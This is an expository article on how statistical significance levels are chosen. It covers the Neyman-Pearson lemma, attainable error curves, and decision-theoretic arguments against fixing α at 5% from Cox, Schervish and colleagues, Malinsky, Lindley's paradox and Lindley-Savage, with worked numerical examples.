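# Choosing Significance Levels by Power and Expected Loss, and the Decision-Theoretic Critique of Neyman-Pearson Testing

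## The two error rates of a test and how they trade off

A statistical hypothesis test is a rule for deciding from data whether to reject a hypothesis, such as that a drug has no effect. Because the data are partly a matter of chance, the test can reject a true hypothesis or fail to reject a false one. With a fixed amount of data, making either mistake rarer makes the other more common, and the test's significance level sets the balance between them. Most researchers set the level at 5%, whatever they are studying and however much data they have. Since the 1950s, critics from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, have argued that the level should depend on what the study can detect and how serious each mistake would be.

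Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson supplied most of the vocabulary for this argument in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). They started from the mathematician Joseph Bertrand's doubt that calculating how rarely chance would group stars so closely could show that the stars form a real system. Neyman and Pearson agreed that no such calculation can by itself give valuable evidence that one particular hypothesis is true or false. They proposed instead to treat a test as a rule of behaviour, judged by how seldom it leads to error over a long run of problems. The error rates are therefore properties of the rule, and a rule that rejects true hypotheses 5% of the time does not leave each rejected hypothesis with a 5% chance of being true.

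### One example at three sample sizes

Pericchi and Pereira (2013), in *Changing the paradigm of fixed significance levels*, use an example simple enough to check by hand, adapted from a textbook by the statistician Morris DeGroot. Measurements follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 3 and a mean of either −1 or 1. The null hypothesis, which the test may reject, is that the mean is −1, and the alternative, which the test should detect, is that it is 1. A researcher averages n measurements and rejects the null hypothesis if the average is high enough.

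If the mean is −1 and the researcher rejects, the result is a false positive, or type I error. The significance level, α, is the probability of this error, and the researcher fixes it before seeing the data. If the mean is 1 and the researcher fails to reject, the result is a false negative, or type II error, which has probability β. The power of the test, 1 − β, is the probability of rejecting when the mean is 1.

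With 20 measurements, the average scatters around the true mean with a standard error of 3/√20, or 0.67. A normal variable lands more than 1.645 standard errors above its mean one time in twenty, so at a level of 5% the cut-off for rejection is −1 + 1.645 × 0.67, or 0.10. If the alternative holds, the average scatters around 1 and falls below 0.10 with probability 0.091. This probability is β, and the test's power is therefore about 91%. According to Pericchi and Pereira, the designers wanted an α of 0.05 and a β of 0.1, calculated that this required 19.25 measurements, and rounded up.

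The planned sample size might change, however. Half the participants might drop out, leaving 10 measurements, or the laboratory might find that 100 measurements cost no more than 20. If the level stays at 5%, only the cut-off and β change with the sample size.

| Measurements (n) | Standard error | Signal size (θ) | Reject if the average exceeds | β | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 2.11 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 68% |
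| 20 | 0.67 | 2.98 | 0.10 | 0.091 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.30 | 6.67 | −0.51 | 0.00000026 | 99.99997% |

The signal size θ is the effect to be detected divided by the standard error of its estimate. Here the effect is the distance of 2 between the two means, so θ = 2√n/3. Because θ grows with the square root of the sample size, ten times the data makes it a little over three times as large. This increase shrinks β more than a millionfold while α stays the same.

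β always refers to a stated alternative. Had the researcher cared about a mean of 0 instead of 1, the same 20 measurements and the same cut-off would give a β of 0.56. Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who did most to spread significance testing, held this against the whole idea. As Lehmann (1993), in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses*, recounts, Fisher accepted that an experiment should be sensitive but denied that anyone could put a figure on its sensitivity, since the frequency of type II errors depends on how closely the unknown truth resembles the null hypothesis. The difficulty is real, but choosing an alternative does not require knowing the truth. It requires saying which effect would matter. Grieve (2015), in *How to test hypotheses if you must*, notes that the international guideline on statistics in drug trials lets the planners of a trial base this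 choice either on the smallest effect that would matter in treating patients or on the effect they expect the new drug to have.

### Why the likelihood ratio gives the best test

Nothing so far explains why the researcher should look at the average, or reject only when it is high. Many other rules also have an α of 5%. One could reject whenever the first measurement exceeds 3.93, and ignore the rest. Neyman and Pearson wanted the rule with the lowest β among all those with the same α, and they found that it depends on a single quantity, the likelihood ratio: the probability of the data under the alternative divided by their probability under the null hypothesis. (For continuous measurements, probability densities take the place of probabilities.)

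In the example the ratio depends on the data only through the average, x̄:

likelihood ratio = exp(2n·x̄/9)

An average of 0 is midway between the two means, so the ratio is 1 at any sample size. An average of 0.5 is about 9 times as probable under the alternative as under the null hypothesis with 20 measurements, and about 67,000 times as probable with 100.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma concerns two simple hypotheses, meaning hypotheses that each specify the probability of every possible outcome completely. Choose a constant c, reject the null hypothesis whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds c, and call the resulting false-positive rate α. The lemma states that no other test with a false-positive rate of α or less has a lower β. (Neyman and Pearson wrote the condition the other way up, rejecting where the null probability is at most k times the alternative probability, so their k is 1/c.)

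A test is defined by the set of outcomes that lead to rejection. Adding an outcome to this set raises the false-positive rate by the outcome's probability under the null hypothesis, and raises the power by its probability under the alternative. The likelihood ratio, which is the second probability divided by the first, is therefore the power gained per unit of false-positive rate. We get the most power for a given α by adding outcomes in order from the highest likelihood ratio to the lowest, stopping when the false-positive rate reaches α.

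The proof compares the likelihood-ratio test with a rival that has the same α but a different list of outcomes that reject the null hypothesis. Removing the outcomes that appear on both lists leaves each list with the same total probability under the null hypothesis, because the totals were equal to begin with. The outcomes left on the likelihood-ratio list all have ratios above c, so together they are more than c times as probable under the alternative as under the null hypothesis. Those left on the rival's list have ratios of c or less, so together they are at most c times as probable. The rival therefore detects the alternative less often, or at best equally often if the lists hardly differ.

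A poor list of results that lead to rejection can raise β considerably. A researcher with 20 measurements who splits the 5% between the two tails, and rejects for averages far from −1 in either direction, has a β of 0.15 against the mean of 1, compared with 0.091 for the one-sided test. Half of the 5% is assigned to averages below −2.31, and even the one most favourable to the alternative is about 29,000 times more probable under the null hypothesis. Neyman and Pearson gave a less obvious example, in which they tested whether a population's standard deviation was larger than supposed, using five observations, a known mean and an α of 1%. The best test measures the scatter around the known mean. Researchers had probably often used the sample variance instead, which measures scatter around the sample's own average. When the true standard deviation was twice the supposed one, β was 0.42 for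 the best test and 0.49 for the test using the sample variance. When it was three times as large, β was 0.11 and 0.17 respectively.

In the running example the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the average, so rejecting when the ratio is high amounts to rejecting when the average is high, and the lemma gives the familiar test. For a given α, the same cut-off is best against every alternative mean above −1, and only β changes with the alternative. If the true mean might lie on either side of −1, no single test is best against every alternative, but the two-sided test is a reasonable compromise.

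The lemma gives the best test for a given α, such as 5% or 1%. It gives no reason to prefer one level to the other or, as the statistician Stephen Senn has remarked in a passage that Grieve quotes, to use the same α every time.

### The attainable curve

For each α, the best test is the one with the lowest β. Plotting this lowest β against α gives the study's attainable curve. Any test that falls above the curve does not make full use of the data. Getting below the curve requires more or better data.

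For the normal example the equation takes only a few lines. Let z be the critical value: the number of standard errors above the null mean at which rejection begins. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below x. Then

α = 1 − Φ(z).

The alternative mean lies θ standard errors above the null mean. Measured from the alternative mean, then, the cut-off lies at z − θ. The test misses the alternative when the average falls below the cut-off, which happens with probability

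β = Φ(z − θ).

Lowering z traces out the curve from α = 0 and β = 1, where the researcher never rejects, to α = 1 and β = 0, where the researcher always rejects. Ignoring the data and rejecting at random with probability α gives the straight line between those endpoints, on which α + β = 1. The test's curve lies below that line, and the larger θ is, the further below it lies.

| α | β with 10 measurements | β with 20 | β with 100 |
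|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.000007 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.091 | 0.00000026 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.045 | 0.00000004 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.016 | 0.000000003 |

Down each column, the false negative rate rises as α falls. With 20 measurements, lowering α from 10% to 5% reduces the false positive rate by five percentage points and raises the false negative rate by less than five. Lowering α from 5% to 1% reduces the false positive rate by four points but raises the false negative rate by more than sixteen. The smaller α already is, the more false negatives each further one-point reduction adds.

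The slope of the curve gives these terms exactly. Write φ for the height of the standard normal curve, which is the derivative of Φ. A small change in z changes α at the rate −φ(z) and changes β at the rate φ(z − θ). Dividing the second by the first,

dβ/dα = −φ(z − θ)/φ(z) = −exp(θz − θ²/2).

The numerator is the density of the data at the cut-off under the alternative, and the denominator is their density under the null hypothesis. The slope is thus minus the likelihood ratio at the cut-off, and this holds beyond the normal case. If the cut-off is lowered slightly, the test also rejects the outcomes just below it. These outcomes raise α by their probability under the null hypothesis and lower β by their probability under the alternative, so the reduction in β per unit increase in α is the second probability divided by the first.

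At a level of 5% and 20 measurements the slope is −1.58, so cutting α by a tenth of a percentage point raises β by about 0.16 points. With 10 measurements the slope at the same level is −3.5, and the same cut raises β by more than twice as much. With 100 measurements the slope is about −0.000013, and the cut barely changes β. A researcher who keeps to 5% in all three studies is therefore trading false positives against false negatives at very different rates, and the decision theorists' central complaint concerns whether anyone could have a good reason to do so.

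More data moves the whole curve toward the origin, where both error rates are zero. The two rates are equal where the cut-off is an average of 0 and the curve's slope is −1, and each is then Φ(−θ/2). This shared rate is 14.6% with 10 measurements, 6.8% with 20, and 0.043% with 100. A researcher with a larger sample can use the improvement to lower β, α, or both, and holding α at 5% uses all of it to lower β.

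### Where 5% and 80% came from

According to Lehmann, nineteenth-century users of tests informally estimated what is now called a p-value, the probability under the null hypothesis of data at least as extreme as those observed, and rejected the hypothesis if that probability looked small. Fisher's 1925 textbook for research workers recommended 5% as the standard, with 1% for those who wanted something stricter. His tables strengthened the habit of using fixed levels. They gave cut-offs for a few selected levels instead of whole distributions, so readers could see at once whether a result passed 5% but could only bracket its p-value. Fisher may have confirmed a custom more than he created one. Lehmann cites a historical argument that scientists already used two standard deviations, or three "probable errors", as a yardstick, and both correspond to roughly 5%. In a 1929 passage quoted in *on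 the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023), Fisher called one in twenty "an arbitrary, but convenient, level of significance".

The tables also influenced the rival theory. In a 1978 letter that Lehmann found among Neyman's papers, Pearson wrote that without the tables he and Neyman would not have thought so readily of controlling the first kind of error.

A convention for power came much later. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed 80%. In *A Power Primer*, Cohen (1992) argues that a materially lower figure would run too great a risk of missing real effects, and a materially higher one would require larger samples than most investigators have the resources to collect. With an α of 0.05, a power of 80% makes β 0.20, or four times α, which fit the common view among scientists that a false claim is worse than a missed discovery. Cohen meant the figure as a fallback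 for researchers who had no better basis for choosing.

In much published research, researchers set α by custom and let β depend on whatever sample was available. When Cohen reviewed the 1960 volume of a leading journal of abnormal psychology, he found that the average study had a 48% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. A later review by two other psychologists found that only two of 54 articles from 1984 mentioned power, and none estimated it.

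### Who should strike the balance

Neyman and Pearson did not recommend a standard significance level. They observed that in some cases it matters more to avoid the first kind of error and in others the second, and they cited the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's problem of how many votes a court of judges should need to convict a prisoner. Requiring more votes protects the innocent but frees more of the guilty. They asked, "Is it more serious to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty?" and answered that it depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, on the danger from criminals who go free, and on the ethical views of the day. They concluded that mathematics can show how to control and minimise the risks of error, but that the choice of balance between them "must be left to the investigator".

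That remark sits oddly with the later reputation of Neyman-Pearson testing as a mechanical procedure at a fixed 5%. It also leaves the investigator without much help, because it names some of the considerations and gives no way to combine them. Decision theory combines them by assigning each error a loss and each hypothesis a prior probability, meaning the probability it had before the data came in. The expected loss of a test is then

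The expected loss from a test's errors depends on its false positive rate, α, and its false negative rate, β. It equals (prior probability of null × loss from a false positive) × α + (prior probability of alternative × loss from a false negative) × β.

Only the relative size of the two brackets matters when comparing tests of the same hypotheses. Dividing through by the second bracket leaves ωα + β, where the error weight ω is

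ω = (prior probability of null × loss from a false positive) / (prior probability of alternative × loss from a false negative).

The error weight ω measures how much a unit of α counts relative to a unit of β. False positives weigh more when ω is above 1, which gives a researcher reason to demand stronger data before rejecting the null hypothesis, and false negatives weigh more when ω is below 1. If the two hypotheses are equally probable beforehand and a false positive does three times the harm of a false negative, ω is 3. If the null hypothesis is also twice as probable as the alternative, ω is 6. Grieve's ω follows this convention, but Pericchi and Pereira use the reciprocal, b/a, so a large value in their formulas means that false negatives weigh more.

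Prior probabilities belong in the weight ω because a researcher can commit a type I error only when the null hypothesis is true. A laboratory might run many studies like the one with 20 measurements, always at the 5% level, in a field where nine null hypotheses in ten are true. Of every 1,000 studies, 900 have a true null hypothesis and yield 45 false positives, while the other 100 yield about 91 correct rejections, so a third of the rejections are wrong. In a field where half of the null hypotheses are true, the same test at the same level would make about one wrong rejection in twenty. Even if the two kinds of error do equal harm, ω is 9 in the first field and 1 in the second. On the attainable curve at the 5% level, a slight increase in α reduces β by 1.58 times as much, which is worthwhile when ω is 1 but not when it is 9.

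## Why using 5% at every sample size can be beaten on both error rates

In the running example, with α kept at 5%, β falls from 0.32 with 10 measurements to 0.091 with 20 and 0.00000026 with 100. With the planned 20 measurements, the false positive rate is about half the false negative rate. With 100, as Pericchi and Pereira point out, it is about 195,000 times the false negative rate. Suppose the average of the 100 measurements is −0.5, just above the cut-off. The test rejects the null hypothesis, even though the average is 1.67 standard errors from the null mean of −1 and 5 standard errors from the alternative mean of 1, which makes the data about 67,000 times more probable under the null hypothesis.

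A defender of the 5% level could accept this, since a one-in-twenty risk of a false positive may be tolerable and a β close to zero harms nobody. Each of the three tests also lies on its study's attainable curve, so no other test of the same data improves on both error rates. But across two studies taken together, we can lower both overall error rates by using a different significance level in each.

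### Moving false positives from one study to another

The argument goes back to an example in Cox's *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (1958). A coin toss decides whether a researcher gets one measurement from a noisy source, with standard deviation σ₁, or from a precise source, with a much smaller standard deviation σ₂. The researcher knows which source was used and tests a mean of 0 against an alternative mean of about σ₁. Testing at 5% in either case means rejecting a mean of 0 when the measurement is above 1.64σ₁ for the noisy source or above 1.64σ₂ for the precise one.

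Cox pointed out that another test has more power at the same overall false positive rate. It rejects above 1.28σ₁ if the source is noisy and above 5σ₂ if it is precise. The false positive rate is then 10% for the noisy source and almost zero for the precise one, so the average is still 5%. The higher cut-off for the precise source loses almost no power because the alternative is so many multiples of σ₂ away from 0. If the alternative is exactly σ₁, power rises from 26% to 39% with the noisy source and stays close to 100% with the precise one.

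The gain also occurs with a less extreme contrast. For example, researchers might run equal numbers of noisy studies with a signal size of 0.75 and precise studies with a signal size of 3.

| Level in noisy study | Level in precise study | β in noisy study | β in precise study | Average α | Average β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.8146 | 0.0877 | 0.050 | 0.4511 |
| 7% | 3% | 0.7660 | 0.1315 | 0.050 | 0.4488 |
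| 6.2% | 3.6% | 0.7847 | 0.1149 | 0.049 | 0.4498 |

Using 7% in one study and 3% in the other gives the same average α as using 5% in both, but a lower average β. Using 6.2% and 3.6% instead lowers both averages. On these averages, the 5% rule is dominated, meaning that another procedure does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under at least one.

This is possible because the two attainable curves have different slopes at the 5% level, −2.59 in the noisy study and −1.54 in the precise one. Moving a tenth of a percentage point of α from the precise study to the noisy one raises β in the precise study by about 0.15 points and lowers it in the noisy study by about 0.26 points. Further moves keep lowering the average β until the slopes are equal, at levels of about 6.3% for the noisy study and 3.7% for the precise one. Almost any two studies of different precision allow some exchange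 of this kind. In the normal example, two different signal sizes have the same slope at 5% only if they add up to 3.29.

The improvement in the table is tiny, about a quarter of a percentage point of β at best guess and less than half a point at the optimum. It is much larger for the sample sizes in the running example. With 10 measurements in one study and 100 in another, testing both at 5% gives an average β of 16.1%. Testing the small study at 8% and the large one at 0.1% lowers the average α to 4.05% and the average β to 12.1%. The stricter level removes nearly all of the large study's false positives, and that study still misses the alternative less than once in 5,000 times.

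### Bets that lose whatever the truth

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed-Level Testing*, describe the same defect in terms of betting, using an argument by Bruno de Finetti. If the odds a person accepts do not fit any single set of probabilities, an opponent can choose a combination of bets, each acceptable to that person, on which the person loses money whatever happens. Such a combination is called a Dutch book, and a person open to one is incoherent. For statistical tests, coherence means that all the choices of test minimise expected loss under the same prior probabilities.

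Preferring one test to another amounts to betting on whether the null hypothesis is true. Suppose either kind of error costs £1,000. In the noisy study, a test at 6.2% has an expected cost of £62 if the null hypothesis is true and about £785 if the alternative is true. A test at 5% has expected costs of £50 and about £815. A researcher who prefers the 5% test should be willing to exchange the first pair of costs for the second. The exchange gains £12 if the null hypothesis is true and loses about £30 if it is false, so it is a bet on the null hypothesis. In the precise study, preferring 5% to 3.6% is a bet against the null hypothesis.

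| Preference | Result if the null hypothesis is true | Result if the alternative is true |
|---|---|---|
| 5% over 6.2% in the noisy study | +£12.00 | −£29.86 |
| 5% over 3.6% in the precise study | −£14.00 | +£27.21 |
| Both together | −£2.00 | −£2.65 |

The bet in the noisy study is worth taking only if the null hypothesis is at least 2.49 times as probable as the alternative, and the bet in the precise study only if the null is at most 1.94 times as probable. If both studies test the same hypothesis, no prior probability satisfies both conditions, and a researcher who takes both bets loses money whichever hypothesis is true. Schervish and colleagues' theorem states that, in general, some combination of bets like these is certain to lose whenever two choices of test do not both minimise expected loss under a common prior.

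Schervish and colleagues wanted to distinguish slightly incoherent procedures from grossly incoherent ones. A sure loss of £2 doesn't show which kind a procedure is, because doubling every bet would double the loss. Their *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998) proposes dividing the sure loss by an escrow, the money that a party to the bets has to set aside to cover them. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models for Degrees of Incoherence* (1999), also theirs, explains that the rate of loss uses the incoherent bookmaker's escrow as the divisor, while the rate of profit uses the gambler's.

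Suppose, for example, that a bookmaker pays 50p for each of three tickets, exactly one of which will pay out £1. The bookmaker spends £1.50 and is certain to lose 50p, so the rate of loss is one third, however many sets of tickets the bookmaker buys.

For the two tests in the table, the bookmaker's escrow is £43.86, the sum of the most that each bet could lose (£29.86 and £14). The £2 sure loss is 4.6% of the escrow. An opponent who offers levels closer to 5% and adjusts the stakes can raise this share to about 10%. With 10 and 100 measurements, the same calculation gives about 44%. Using a fixed level is therefore a mild fault when studies differ moderately in precision, but it becomes serious when they differ greatly.

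### The same defect without bets

Many scientists find this kind of argument irrelevant. In *Hypothesis Testing, “Dutch Book” Arguments, and Risk*, Malinsky (2015) initially agrees with them, because a physicist looking for a new particle is not placing bets and need not care what a clever gambler could do. Malinsky holds that researchers have a compelling reason to change their methods only if their own commitments lead them to defeat their aims.

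The objection also has a technical part, which concerns the stakes. By the theorem, a losing combination exists for suitable stakes, and Malinsky asks what these would correspond to in a laboratory. They cannot be the number of times a researcher performs each test, since repeating a test on the same data achieves nothing and no one can perform a test 1.7 times. They could be the probabilities of running each test, but then the argument would need Cox's coin toss, and statisticians disagree about what follows from it. If the stakes are only a mathematical device, they work well for measuring incoherence, as Schervish and colleagues intended, but give a non-Bayesian no reason to stop using 5%.

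Malinsky then argues from principles that such a researcher already accepts. The risk of a test is its expected loss under each hypothesis. Researchers trained in classical statistics prefer one test to another of the same sample size if its risk is no higher under either hypothesis and lower under at least one. Malinsky extends this preference to the sum of the risks over several studies. In the two-study example, testing both at 5% has a total risk of £100 if the null hypothesis is true and about £902 if the alternative is true. Testing at 6.2% and 3.6% lowers these totals to £98 and about £900. Anyone who accepts the extended principle therefore has to give up 5% in at least one of the studies. The calculation doesn't involve bets, prior probabilities or coin tosses, and it doesn't require special stakes because the researcher runs each study once.

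The sum assumes that the same hypothesis is true in both studies, as it would be if two laboratories were investigating one effect. If the studies address unrelated questions, the null hypothesis may be true in the noisy study and false in the precise one. The total risk is then about £138 for the 5% rule and £177 for the levels of 6.2% and 3.6%, so the 5% rule does better and is no longer dominated.

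If null hypotheses are equally probable in noisy and precise studies, the 5% rule again has the higher expected loss, whatever that probability is. The 5% level is best in both studies only if the error weight ω, which combines the prior probabilities and the losses, is 2.59 in the noisy study and 1.54 in the precise one. Such a difference is quite possible. With 10 and 100 measurements, however, ω has to be about 270,000 times as large in the small study as in the large one. It is hard to think of a research field in which false positives matter so much less, or null hypotheses are so much rarer, just where researchers happen to have more data.

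Malinsky's example is particle physics, where one hypothesis faces growing amounts of data. Journals there generally publish a claim to have observed a new particle only if the result passes five standard deviations, an α of about 3 in 10 million, regardless of the size of the data set. Physicists justify this strictness by the harm false discoveries do, and more data have frequently overturned claims at three or four standard deviations. ATLAS and CMS, two experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, both passed the threshold for a particle resembling the Higgs boson in July 2012 and went on collecting data. According to Malinsky, physicists could lower their combined risk by letting α fall as the data accumulate, as the statisticians Scott Berry and Kert Viele had worked out for the normal distribution. Malinsky adds that this requires no prior probabilities. Showing that the fixed threshold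 is dominated requires none, but many undominated rules could replace it, and choosing one requires some view of how the two errors compare.

### Whether a single study has to answer for others

A researcher who runs one study of 20 measurements and tests at 5% is using an undominated test. The researcher may well ask why a second study should matter, when someone else might run it or it might never be run.

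Researchers are seldom certain of their sample size in advance. If participants may drop out, a researcher who plans to use 5% however many remain has already chosen a policy for several sample sizes, and another policy may have lower error rates on average. But the sample size is known once the data are collected, and Cox thought this changes the question.

Cox used the two-source example to argue against choosing tests by their average power, not to criticize the 5% level. He accepted the cut-offs of 1.28σ₁ and 5σ₂ for someone who wants a rule with certain long-run properties, though he doubted that those properties were sensible to ask for. For someone who wants to know "what we can learn from the data that we have", he called the test "surely no good". It treats a noisy measurement as more significant than usual because the coin might have landed the other way and led to a precise one.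 Cox thought that possibility was irrelevant when the researcher knows the measurement is noisy, and he preferred to test at 5% within whichever source was actually used.

Fisher called a part of the data an ancillary statistic if its probabilities do not depend on the unknown quantity of interest. The result of the coin toss is an example, and so are the values of the independent variable in an ordinary regression. As a general principle, Cox recommended that researchers calculate error rates as if the ancillary statistic had been fixed in advance at its observed value. Malinsky notes that statisticians still dispute this principle, and he designed the combined-risk argument to avoid relying on it.

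Accepting the principle does not justify the 5% rule, however. The principle requires a researcher to ignore the study that did not take place, but not to use the same α in whichever study did. A researcher can instead fix a likelihood ratio and reject whenever the data are, say, at least 2.4 times as probable under the alternative as under the null hypothesis. This rule obeys the principle because someone with a noisy measurement can apply it without considering the precise one. In the example with signal sizes of 0.75 and 3, the threshold of 2.4 produces levels of about 6.3% and 3.7%, at which raising one level and lowering the other brings no further gain. Cox observed that methods based only on the likelihood ratio avoid his difficulty, since the ratio is the same whether or not one takes the coin toss into account.

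A researcher with a single study can disregard averages over imaginary studies, but still needs a reason for choosing a cut-off. If that reason is the losses from the two errors and the prior probabilities, it supports the same likelihood-ratio cut-off at every sample size, and so an α that changes with sample size. Researchers who keep α constant need a different reason, and usually they treat significance at 5% as a standard amount of evidence against the null hypothesis, whatever the size of the study.

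### Lindley's paradox

In *A Statistical Paradox* (1957), the British statistician Dennis Lindley argued that significance at 5% does not always represent the same amount of evidence. He considered measurements from a normal distribution with a known standard deviation σ. The null hypothesis gives the mean an exact value, such as 0, and the alternative allows any other value in some interval around it. Before the data come in, the null hypothesis has a probability of one half, and the other half is spread evenly over the interval. Lindley then asked how probable the null hypothesis is after a result that only just reaches significance at 5% in a two-sided test, with the sample average 1.96 standard errors from the null value.

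Let σ be 1 and let the interval have a length of 1. With n measurements the standard error is 1/√n. The probability density of the observed average under the null hypothesis is the height of the normal curve at 1.96, which is 0.0584, multiplied by √n. Under the alternative, the average could have fallen almost anywhere in the interval, so its density is close to 1. The data therefore favour the null hypothesis by a factor of 0.0584√n, and

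probability of the null hypothesis = 0.0584 / (0.0584 + 1/√n).

| Measurements (n) | Average that is just significant at 5% | Probability of the null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 0.113 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.85 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.95 |

With 100 measurements, the just-significant result lowers the probability of the null hypothesis from 50% to 37%. With 300 the probability stays at 50%, and with 100,000 it rises to 95%. The just-significant average in the largest sample is 0.006, which is unlikely if the mean is exactly 0, but an average that close to 0 is even less likely if the mean could lie anywhere in the interval. Lindley thought significance levels had worked well in practice because these probabilities rise slowly with sample size, so the levels roughly agree with a Bayesian analysis in studies of moderate size.

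The figures depend on the prior. Spreading the alternative over an interval ten times as wide would multiply the factor in favour of the null hypothesis by ten. Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, used a bell-shaped prior for the alternative, with the same standard deviation as a single measurement. For a result just significant at 5%, they found that the null hypothesis had a probability of 0.35 with one measurement, 0.52 with 50 and 0.82 with 1,000. These probabilities differ from Lindley's, but they also rise towards 1 as the sample grows.

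A more serious objection is to placing a probability of one half on a single exact value, since few treatments have an effect of precisely zero. Lindley replied with a case from genetics. Offspring inherit two genes independently, which is called showing no linkage, unless the genes lie on the same chromosome. In a species with 20 chromosomes of similar length, two genes picked at random therefore have about a 95% chance of showing exactly no linkage. Lindley conceded that in other cases, perhaps the more common ones, researchers only want to know whether an effect is close to zero, and that a special probability for the exact value is then inappropriate. Berger and Sellke were less ready to concede this, since an exact value is often a good approximation to a narrow range. The approximation becomes harder to defend as the sample grows, because a very precise study lets researchers distinguish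 an exact zero from a tiny effect.

Many statisticians have read the paradox as a conflict between Bayesian and classical statistics. Pericchi and Pereira argue that the conflict comes from the fixed significance level and arises even between two classical rules. Their running example tests the null hypothesis against a single alternative value and needs no prior. With 100 measurements, an average of −0.5 is significant at 5%, yet the data favour the null hypothesis by about 67,000 to 1. They compare the 5% rule with one that minimises a weighted sum of α and β, using the weights implied by the original design for 20 measurements. With 20 measurements, both rules reject when the average is more than 1.645 standard errors above the null mean. With 100, the cut-off stays at 1.645 under the 5% rule but rises to 3.40 under the weighted-sum rule.

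As the sample grows further, both error rates of the weighted-sum rule go to zero, but the 5% rule still rejects one true null hypothesis in twenty. If the two errors are equally serious and the weights stand for prior probabilities, the weighted-sum rule rejects exactly when the data make the null hypothesis less probable than the alternative. A Bayesian and a classical statistician who minimises the weighted sum therefore always reach the same decision, and only the fixed-level tester disagrees with them. Lindley made a similar point in 1957, writing that Neyman and Pearson's theory "does not justify the practice of keeping the significance level fixed". He also recalled that Pearson had calculated, in the discussion of an earlier paper, how the level would have to change with the sample size if losses and prior probabilities stayed the same.

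Pericchi and Pereira's diagnosis is convincing for two simple hypotheses. It is less complete for Lindley's problem, where β is different for every possible value of the mean. They average β over the alternatives to get a single sum to minimise, and the weights in this average act as a prior. Their argument therefore doesn't show that a classical statistician who refuses to weight the alternatives would agree with the Bayesian. But that statistician still has to calculate power against some stated alternative, and for any one alternative, using different significance levels in a small study and a large one can lower both overall error rates.

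The statistician I. J. Good recommended requiring smaller p-values in larger samples. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *P values overstate the evidence against the null* (2014), would instead leave the p-value alone and change what researchers infer from it, because a larger study is sensitive to smaller departures from the null hypothesis, and the bounds of a confidence interval show how small they are. An example that Pericchi and Pereira take from the statistician P. R. Freeman shows why this is appealing. In a trial with 20 patients, 15 prefer treatment A to treatment B. In another with two million patients, 1,001,445 prefer A. Both results have a p-value of 0.04, but in the large trial a 95% confidence interval for the share preferring A runs from just above 50.00% to about 50.14%, which makes it clear that the preference is too small to be important.

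Mayo's remedy works for a researcher who reports a result and lets readers judge its size. It helps less when someone has to act on whether the test rejects. With 100 measurements in the running example, that person would reject the null hypothesis at an average of −0.5, even though the alternative mean of 1 lies much farther outside a confidence interval around that average than −1 does.

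## Why a choice of level implies an exchange rate between the errors

Every test on a study's attainable curve has the lowest possible β for its α, so efficiency alone does not determine which one a researcher should use. Neyman and Pearson left the choice to the investigator. Lindley and the American statistician Leonard Savage argued that a consistent investigator has much less freedom, because they must use the same error weight, ω, to choose the test in every study of the same question.

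Lindley and Savage worked this out together in the spring of 1955, according to Sono (2003), in *統計学の基礎に関するサヴェジ氏の再考について*, a Japanese commentary on the 1961 paper in which Savage presented the argument. Savage contrasted their conclusion with Lehmann's treatment of the same choice. Lehmann described a researcher's preferences by indifference curves, each joining pairs of error rates that the researcher finds equally good. He required little more than that the curves slope downwards, since a rise in one error rate can be offset only by a fall in the other. Lindley and Savage concluded that the curves must be parallel straight lines.

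### The argument from mixing tests

Each test corresponds to a point (α, β) in a square, with α on the horizontal axis and β on the vertical axis. Birnbaum (1977), in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory*, sets out the argument formally and then criticises it. The argument requires two assumptions.

The first is that at least two different points are equally good. Birnbaum found this hard to dispute. Anyone prefers (0, 0) to (0, 0.1), and (0, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1). If a test has two equal error rates that rise gradually from 0 to 0.1, it starts out better than (0, 0.1) and ends up worse. Somewhere in between, it should be exactly as good as (0, 0.1), unless the researcher's preference jumps from one to the other without passing through indifference.

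The second assumption concerns choosing a test by lot. Suppose a researcher finds tests P and P′ equally good, and let R be any third test. A lottery selects P with probability k and R otherwise. Its error rates are weighted averages of those of P and R, so it lies on the straight line between them. The assumption is that replacing P with P′ makes this lottery neither better nor worse, because the replacement matters only when the draw does not select R, and the researcher then gets P′ instead of the equally good P.

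Suppose a researcher finds tests with (α, β) equal to (0.02, 0.30) and (0.06, 0.18) equally good. From the first to the second, α rises by 0.04 and β falls by 0.12, three times as much. Mixing each test half and half with a third at (0.10, 0.10) gives (0.06, 0.20) and (0.08, 0.14), which are also equally good by the second assumption. Between these, α rises by 0.02 and β falls by 0.06, again three times as much.

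The general proof works the same way. The two mixtures, kP + (1 − k)R and kP′ + (1 − k)R, differ by k(P − P′), so the segment between them is parallel to the segment from P to P′. If R is P′, the second mixture is also P′, so every point on the segment from P to P′ is as good as its ends, and the indifference curve is straight there. Any point inside the square lies on a line from P to some point on the edge, so it is a mixture of P and that edge point. It therefore lies on a segment of equally good tests parallel to PP′, and overlapping segments join into lines that cross the whole square.

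These lines slope downwards, because otherwise one of two equally good tests would have a lower rate of one error without a higher rate of the other. If the slope is −ω, tests are equally good exactly when they have the same value of ωα + β, and the researcher prefers the test with the lowest value. This is the same choice as minimising expected loss with the error weight ω. Savage concluded, in words that Birnbaum quotes, that you are "a Bayesian, whether you thought you wanted to be or not".

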